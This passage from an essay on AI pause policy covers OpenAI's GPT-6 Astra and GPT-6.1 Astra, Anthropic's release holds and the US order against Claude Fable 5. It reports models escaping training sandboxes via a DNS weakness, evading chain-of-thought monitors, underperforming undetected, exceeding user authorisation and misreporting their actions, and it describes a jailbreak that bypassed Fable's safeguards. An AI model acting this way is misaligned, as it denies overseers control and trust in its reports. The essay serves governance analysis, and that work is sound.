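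| Delaying release | Serious doubt about a model that customers don't have yet | Failed or unfinished tests | Harm during training and internal use |
| Full withdrawal | Vast or irreversible harm that could come soon | A replicated finding, or one credible report if the possible loss is vast | Weights are public, or rivals offer the same help |

Monitoring works best when an attacker needs a long conversation. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its flagship model, OpenAI reasons that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one safeguard. That reasoning is weaker for hacking, where one working exploit may be enough.

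Blocking one kind of request causes little disruption, but a user can still build an attack from steps that are each permitted, spread over several sessions and accounts. OpenAI partly addresses this by making Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

Vetting users preserves most of the benefit to defenders. With the access OpenAI gives approved security staff under its Daybreak Blue programme, Astra completed 100% of a set of tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But vetting can't stop someone who has taken over an approved account, and it does little to stop a model from attacking targets nobody asked it to attack.

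A delay before release is less disruptive than a withdrawal of the same length because no customer has built anything around the model yet. Developers should therefore run their slowest tests before launch. If a warning arrives after launch and there is little time to assess it, it can be sensible to start with a broad restriction and narrow it as evidence comes in.

### Two overlapping pauses at OpenAI

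*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's pause after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The company first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which work could resume.

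OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks, often by running code and using tools, and receives a reward for success. A model that escapes its test environment can therefore do real damage before anyone outside the company has used it. OpenAI spent the two weeks hardening the environments, attacking them itself to look for weaknesses, and extending its monitoring.

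The second pause concerned Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. OpenAI had paused training mainly because of how models had behaved and how poorly it had contained them, while the Astra pause was a response to what one model might be able to do. Accounts often merge the two, partly because the two-week training pause also covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI blurred the distinction further by telling reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

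On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection of the weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools, whether or not it was part of training. As of 18 August OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the more secure systems, and was giving priority to safety research.

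OpenAI decided to delay Astra's release without a government order. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

### The tests that confirmed the suspicion

OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks testing Astra further. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra may have seen those flaws in training, which makes the score weaker evidence of this ability. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes an example from the system card in which Astra was given the details of one flaw, failed to exploit it, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to get in.

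OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. All 20 became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, while producing much less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Specialists then set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a file in the browser. In the operating system test, it found several previously unknown flaws and, within 12 hours, used one to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine.

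An outside company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Astra found a flaw that let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

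On 1 September OpenAI announced that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. The part of the definition most relevant to OpenAI's tests requires working attacks on *many* hardened, critical systems without human help. One browser and one operating system are rather few, and Irregular's result is evidence against the classification, though its testers may not have elicited everything Astra could do. So even the confirmed classification was partly precautionary. It still seems right to me, or at least much safer than the alternative, and the LessWrong post accepts it, though it criticizes much else in the system card.

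### What the limited release limited

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted advanced cybersecurity work for longer, initially allowing it only for a small group of testers.

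This suits the danger of misuse fairly well. Ordinary customers could use Astra for most things, and attackers had to get past several layers of safeguards to reach its most dangerous ability. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would not be enough, because ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI relies on classifiers and account monitoring to catch people who keep trying.

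The evidence about Astra's behaviour was harder to interpret. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking tasks and placed decoys in the surrounding systems, which a model could try to break into instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra never did. This may be a real improvement, but Astra may also have recognised the trap. The LessWrong post notes that in simulations of ordinary work, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. It argues that a sudden fall to zero, in exactly the situation where a model would be caught, is more alarming than a partial improvement.

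The zero deserves less weight than OpenAI gave it, although a model with better training would also produce a zero. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

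OpenAI also admits that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Astra has more control over that text and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. Transformer describes the system card as a picture of a model that researchers cannot understand or confidently control. That is harsh, but OpenAI was relying on monitors as its second line of defence while its own tests showed they were becoming less effective.

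### Whether OpenAI followed its rule for Critical models

Some of Astra's development continued throughout August, although OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires work on a Critical model to halt until the company has specified safeguards.

OpenAI has a plausible defence. On 7 August it only suspected that Astra was Critical, and when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, the framework requires the company to start work on safeguards but not to stop development. OpenAI did more than this by pausing the work that did not meet its new requirements. It had requirements in place by the time it announced the confirmed level.

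On a stricter reading, the rule called for a complete halt if Astra was already Critical on 7 August and OpenAI had not yet finished specifying the safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had defined its stronger security requirements "over the subsequent weeks" after the Hugging Face incident, and was still putting them into practice. Fortune also read the commitment strictly, as a promise to pause development once a model reached the threshold.

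OpenAI probably complied with the rule's wording, but the rule is weaker than it sounds, because the company decides when a suspicion becomes a finding and can keep developing a model for as long as testing continues. The rule also requires the company only to specify safeguards, which is much easier than showing that they work. A rule meant for suspected capabilities should take effect when the company first announces that it can't rule out the Critical level, and it should define exactly which work may continue.

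### The restart on 28 August

After the two-week pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had put new safety and security requirements in place. It restarted the run on 28 August but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later, it announced that Astra was Critical. The restarted run was for future versions of Astra, so outsiders learned how dangerous OpenAI considered the current version only after work on its successors had resumed.

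OpenAI later disclosed that it had been training a new internal model since the same day, with "unprecedented performance" on its benchmarks. According to calculations in the LessWrong post, about 10,000 agents were working together on a famous mathematical problem by 1 September, using a model only four days into training. The post's conclusion is that pauses of a few weeks will not matter very much if OpenAI can get a generation ahead of Astra that fast.

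This is a good argument against short pauses as a way of slowing AI progress. But OpenAI's stated purpose was to repair the environments in which its models train, and a few weeks can be enough for that. Its pause is better judged by whether the repairs worked, and an incident on 20 September suggests that they were incomplete.

### The 30-minute rule

As part of its August changes, OpenAI set up a chain of monitors for its training runs and tests. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine what the model did and, where available, its reasoning. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

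OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively, within another 30 minutes, that the alarm is false.

This rule works very well for a small pause. Uncertainty triggers the pause automatically, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to continue. The rule can be worth using even with many false alarms. Suppose 19 alerts in 20 are false, staff can't clear any of them in time, and each needless pause wastes $50,000 of computing. The rule then costs $950,000 for every real breach it interrupts, which is cheap if the breach would have reached another company's systems. The same rule would be far too strict for a model with millions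 of customers, where a single false alarm might cost more than that in an hour.

On 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to have no internet access, reached a public chatbot by exploiting a weakness in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The monitor was fast enough, but the human part of the procedure was too slow. If this was a highest-priority alert, stopping the run took about five times as long as the rule allows.

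An automatic stop would remove much of this delay. OpenAI already uses one in its public service, where Astra's task halts if the monitor flags it, and a ChatGPT user may have to review the action before it continues. The company could do the same in its training runs and have staff decide afterwards whether to resume, but this would not help if the monitor missed the problem.

After this incident, OpenAI again paused training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had taken further precautions. This was the third pause in about two months, and outsiders still had no published test for when the pause should end.

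### What a restart condition should contain

A restart condition is a finding or safeguard, stated in advance, that ends a pause. Without one, people who want the model back can lower the standard as losses grow, and others can prolong the pause by asking for more tests. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), an early proposal for AI developers, included the basic idea. If a developer's model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause certain work, other developers would pause related work, and each would resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

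A good restart condition names a test and the result that will count as a pass. For example, the developer could require no unauthorised action in 300 independent tasks, which would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 1%. A condition like "when we are satisfied with the safeguards" names no test. The tasks have to be new, because otherwise the model could pass after being trained on the failures that caused the pause, even if the underlying problem remained.

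A pause should have a deadline based on how long it takes to test for the suspected capability. A developer might need two days to reproduce a jailbreak, two weeks to compare several models, or several months to complete a laboratory trial. If the only test that could settle the question takes a year, the developer should acknowledge that it is considering a year-long pause and weigh the consequences accordingly.

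Someone other than the developer should check the result. The checker needs access to the model and the raw test records, and should be free to report that the developer failed. The checker can be a government agency, or an independent testing group whose next contract doesn't depend on what it finds.

The hardest part is choosing what happens if the pause reaches its deadline before the question is settled. Staying paused is the safer default when the harm could be vast or irreversible, but the right default also depends on who controls the evidence. If the developer has to run the test, the model should stay paused, which gives the developer a strong reason to finish. If a government agency has to run it, staying paused rewards the agency for doing nothing, so it is usually better for the pause to lapse unless the agency renews it and gives reasons. In either case, the default can be a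 narrower measure, such as replacing full withdrawal with access for vetted users only.

In the summer of 2026, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security exit criteria before returning to its old job. Each team's return therefore depended on finishing the work, though Anthropic itself judged whether the criteria had been met.

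### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had much better figures when they recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on 13 April 2021. They had reports of six women, aged 18 to 48, who had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. One had died. More than 6.8 million people in the United States had received the vaccine, so the known rate was less than one case per million doses.

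The agencies did not know whether the vaccine had caused the clots. They acted partly because doctors normally treat clots with heparin, which could be dangerous for these patients. The pause gave them time to warn doctors and look for unreported cases. It also disrupted vaccination fairly little, since Johnson & Johnson accounted for less than 5% of the COVID-19 vaccinations given in the country and two other vaccines were available.

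The procedure had most of what a good restart condition needs. The agencies named an outside committee of experts to review the evidence, set its first meeting for the next day, and kept the pause in place until the review was complete. They expected this to take days. At the first meeting the committee declined to vote because it wanted more data. It met again on 23 April and recommended resuming vaccination, and the agencies lifted the pause that day. But they had not said in advance what rate of clotting would lead them to resume or stop for good.

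In those ten days the number of confirmed cases rose from six to 15, among about 8 million doses, partly because the count now included clots outside the brain. All 15 patients were women, and three had died. The rate was about seven per million among women aged 18 to 49 and about one per million among older women. So the suspicion was correct, and the risk was larger than the first reports suggested, but the committee judged that the vaccine still prevented far more harm than it caused. The agencies added a warning about the risk to women under 50.

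The effect on vaccination is harder to measure. KFF, a health research organisation, surveyed American adults in the second half of April. Fewer than half were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with about two-thirds for each of the other two. About one in five unvaccinated adults said that the news had changed their mind about vaccination in some way. But the share of all adults who had been vaccinated, or wanted to be as soon as possible, was slightly higher than in March. The pause seems to have hurt confidence in that vaccine much more than it hurt vaccination overall.

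Total vaccinations fell from roughly 3.4 million doses a day in mid-April to about 2 million a month later. The decline began at almost the same time as the pause, but a fall was likely anyway, because by then most of the people who were keen to be vaccinated had already had a dose. The pause also applied to the whole country at once, so there were no unaffected states to compare with. Any estimate of how many vaccinations the pause prevented therefore depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it.

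The agencies kept counting cases after the restart, which allowed them to revise their decision. By the spring of 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and in May it limited the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another one.

An AI developer could copy a lot of this, particularly the outside committee with a fixed meeting date. It would struggle to count cases, though, because doctors can recognise a rare clot and report it, while a company whose network has been attacked seldom knows which AI model the attacker used.

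### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the first Astra, in October 2026, but shelved the release in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the earlier model. GPT-6.1 sometimes went beyond what the user had authorised without asking, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

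Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes a model more useful, but it was also part of the problem, because a persistent model may keep going when it should stop and ask.

Delaying the release was the right kind of measure because the concern was what the model tended to do, and vetting customers would have done little about that. A delay was also less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already relied on. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, compares releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He adds that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

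The decision is a much weaker example of a restart condition. OpenAI did not publish the standard the model had failed to meet, set a date for retesting it, or name an outsider who would check the result. Reports also describe the decision differently. Rai calls the release shelved, Mint uses both "pauses" and "scrapped", and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, calls it cancelled. A published condition would have made clear whether this was a pause. The default was at least safe, since the model stays unreleased if OpenAI does nothing.

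Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance initiative at Oxford, welcomed the decision but wanted independent oversight of how OpenAI reached it. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared does not necessarily fix it. A fair restart condition for GPT-6.1 would therefore use tasks that OpenAI had never seen and compare the model's report of its work with a complete log of its actions. An outside group could do this in a few weeks, because a mismatch between a report and a log is far easier to establish than someone's ability to make a pathogen.

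### Anthropic's hold on general releases

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which did not yet meet the standard he believed more capable models needed. Anthropic had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both statements but treats the six weeks as the length of the release pause. The six weeks refer to the start of training for the next model, and Amodei gave no end date for the release pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* correctly distinguishes the release pause from the training delay.

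Keeping the model from the general public while its classifiers are inadequate suits the danger Amodei described, because the classifiers are meant to stop malicious customers from misusing a capable model. His wording also leaves room to serve selected customers in the meantime.

This restart condition is better than OpenAI's for GPT-6.1 because it at least names the safeguard that has to improve. But Anthropic did not publish the standard or say how far short the classifiers fell. It could have committed to resuming only after outside experts had spent a minimum number of hours trying and failing to jailbreak the model. The training delay is due to end in January, but Amodei said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. That is a sensible default, but Anthropic alone decides what counts as progress.

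Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. This restriction has the opposite fault, because it has a fixed length but no test and so ends after two weeks whatever anyone has found.

The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot confirm such pauses, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see training begin. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

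Events earlier in the year support the objection. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic maintained in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). The public had no independent way to detect that pause.

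Some evidence suggests that the delay in training is real. Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a new base model, so that the company could better protect its weights. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. This evidence supports only the training delay. Outsiders can't verify the hold on releases, because they can see that a model is not on sale but not whether it was ready to sell.

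Anthropic could let outsiders check its pauses without revealing how its models work. Johnson reports that it has already given outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. Anthropic could let one of them inspect its release plans and computing logs, and publish a short statement on whether each pause took place and why it ended. For future pauses, it could publish a hash of its planned launch date when it sets the date, and reveal the date later. This would prove that Anthropic did not invent the date afterwards, though only someone inside the company could tell whether the plan had been serious.

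## When a government orders the pause

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. No government had previously forced an AI model out of general use, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article whose publisher discloses a tie to Amazon's board. The department withdrew the order 18 days later.

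### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Fable 5 was for general use, with classifiers meant to block access to the model's hacking ability.

Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was also worried about the cyber abilities of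 other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened on 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified "national security threat". According to Tom's Hardware, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote the next day that Amodei had refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic denied this, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

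Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everybody. The programmer Simon Willison was running a script that queried Fable about once a minute, and his *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records the first failure at 9:59 p.m. Fable therefore stayed up for more than seven hours after the deadline that Anthropic's source described. Even if officials believed that the 90 minutes mattered, they had no means of enforcing the deadline.

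### What the officials had seen

Most of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic, which had a product offline and was preparing to sell shares. According to Anthropic, the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

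Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the bypass, and Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so the complaint is weaker than it sounds. Still, Anthropic could not know whether the government had other reasons.

There are signs that it did. A few weeks earlier, officials had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had let a foreign organisation with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company revoked access when asked. Herrera and Nolan also cite a report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable came out. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among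 the reported motives.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave the fullest official explanation in testimony to Congress in July. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He also confirmed that no other agencies had reviewed the order. The government has apparently not published any evaluation from before 12 June, so outsiders have to take his word that it was serious.

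Much of the disagreement was about what to measure. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. So the official was judging Fable by the most its underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic judged it by what the bypass had actually released. The official's concern has some basis, since one flaw in a safeguard is some evidence of larger flaws. But it is weak evidence, because testers find minor jailbreaks in every model, including those whose main defences hold.

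Outside opinion mostly favoured Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. She was not a wholly independent choice of reviewer, because Anthropic had shown her the report. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Their signatures are much weaker evidence than her assessment unless they had also read the report.

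### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By 16 June the talks had reached an impasse, and the press reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, while Fable stayed restricted. The version with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense because the main protection against misuse of Mythos 5 is the choice of who gets it.

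Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back in service the next day. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to the diversion risks the models "now presented", meaning that they might end up in the wrong hands. He did not say whether the original suspicion had been right. According to Bove (2026), he also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a claim that would be hard for anyone to check.

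By then Anthropic had repeated the Amazon work with weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did not publish success rates or say how much help each model received, and such comparisons are easy to rig when those details are missing. But it named the models, and Amazon, which took part in the review, could have contradicted a false claim.

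Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws, so if Anthropic's tests are right, the fix removed almost no danger. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported this, but if CAISI did consider the old safeguards that strong, that is the most damaging fact for the government's case.

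### The order on the evidence of 12 June

Officials had a credible report about a model that its developer described as too dangerous to release without safeguards, and the report came from a company with no obvious reason to hurt its own investment. Suppose they put the chance that the bypass exposed Mythos-level hacking at 10%. With the invented figures used earlier, that would justify a withdrawal if the possible loss was $1 trillion (a threshold of 4%) but not if it was $50 billion (a threshold of 80%). Bessent feared attacks on the global financial system, so he presumably had the larger sort of loss in mind.

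The danger was not especially imminent. There is no sign that anyone had published the technique, though an ordinary user could have stumbled on a prompt that simple. Anthropic also said that day that other public models could do the same thing. Officials had reason to doubt a company defending its own product, but they could have had CAISI test the claim over the weekend.

A restriction of two or three days while CAISI ran that comparison was therefore defensible, but it could probably have been narrower than a withdrawal. For example, Fable could have passed every request about software vulnerabilities to a weaker model, as Anthropic later arranged for the requests its new classifier blocked.

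The actual order was much harder to defend. It sorted users by nationality, which has little to do with a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. It also covered Mythos 5, although the bypass concerned safeguards that only Fable had, so organisations using Mythos 5 to repair critical software lost access to it. The order applied "until further notice" (letter quoted in News Times, 2026) and set no condition for ending it.

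### The order on the evidence of 30 June

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the suspension prevented almost none of the harm that worried officials, because attackers could get the same help from at least eight other models, including a Chinese one that the order could not cover. Customers lost their most capable model for 18 days and got back a version that blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports complaints about refused biology questions and restricted coding tasks.

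The order led Anthropic to promise the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. These commitments are useful, but an emergency order is a bad way to obtain them. Other developers may conclude that the government will use a safety scare to extract concessions, and one of them might then conceal the next jailbreak of its own model.

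Officials were not necessarily wrong to act on the suspicion, even though it turned out to be mostly unfounded. Their worse mistake was leaving the order in place for so long after they could have checked. After the first few days, the order became harder to defend each day, but nothing in it gave them a reason to hurry.

If the government ordered the pause mainly because of Chinese access to Mythos, the comparison with weaker models is largely irrelevant, and only evidence the government has not released could justify the order. The public debate about the jailbreak would also have been partly misdirected.

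### Anthropic's four criteria for rating jailbreaks

When it announced Fable's return, Anthropic proposed that the industry rate jailbreaks on a common scale, so that developers and governments would know which ones called for urgent action. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. There are four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
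- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack. One that works on the first prompt scores high, and one that needs skilled prompting and many retries scores low.
- *Discoverability* is how easily someone could obtain the technique. A method already posted online scores high.

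Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease and discoverability roughly measure imminence, or how soon the attacker could use it.

Simply adding up the scores would be a mistake, as the Amazon finding shows. Based on Anthropic's description, it would score very low for capability gain but probably high for ease and discoverability, since the prompt was close to what a defender would type anyway. The total would be middling even though the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic's later draft avoids this by ending the assessment when there is no capability gain, as in its Log4Shell example.

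Averaging the scores also understates some risks. A jailbreak that provides world-class hacking ability but takes a skilled team a month to operate would score low on ease and discoverability, even though a hostile state has skilled teams. A large capability gain should therefore count for a lot even if everything else scores low.

None of the criteria measures how much damage the attack would do, or whether anyone could repair it. A jailbreak that made a model far better than existing tools at defacing websites would have a high capability gain, but it would be less alarming than one that made a model modestly better at making pathogens. A government would need to add criteria for severity and reversibility before using the ratings to decide on a pause.

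The proposal also contains no threshold for pausing. For the worst class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, so the rating would come too late to be much use.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scheme with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. An independent forum maintains that system, but an AI developer would be rating a disputed jailbreak of its own product. According to AI Frontiers, outside testers already complain that laboratories contest the severity of findings and decide alone how fast to fix them. Anthropic published what it called an early draft of the scheme soon after Fable returned. The industry had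 apparently not agreed on a final version by early December 2026.

### Whether using a model is an export

US export controls let the government require a licence before someone sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. They also cover releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has done this fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security.

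Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence and on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The rule covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and requires an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach a military intelligence user or serve a military intelligence use. Yet the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons, and Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence use he had in mind, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out.

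A harder legal problem is whether a customer who types a question into Fable receives an export. The customer gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, which stay on the developer's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. It has also held that a technology is not released just because someone could gain access to it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

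The government has two possible replies. The first is that a foreign laboratory could extract some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own model on a huge number of the other model's answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with much work, recover the original code from it, so the possibility of extraction has not been enough before. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), which finds the legal authority plausible, offers the second reply. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon could itself be controlled technology. To justify blocking every answer on that basis, however, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards don't reliably stop the dangerous ones, and the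 two sides disagreed about whether they do.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that the government's case is persuasive because officials should stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A small company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew the order. Congress exempted export control decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agency action, so courts can do less in these cases than in most disputes with an agency.

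### Which laws let a government stop a model

| Law | What a government can do | What it has to show | Main weakness for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Require a licence for foreign access, at once | An unacceptable risk of military intelligence use, or a need for interim controls | May not cover use of a hosted model |
| EU AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Test a model, then require safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Serious, substantiated concern for safeguards; necessity for withdrawal | No emergency timetable |
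| California's SB 53 | Fine a developer | A breach of its reporting duties or its own safety framework | No power to stop a model |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fine a developer, from 1 January 2027 | A breach of similar duties | No power to stop a model |

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents are insufficient, or when the office wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. A warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint outside experts to test it.

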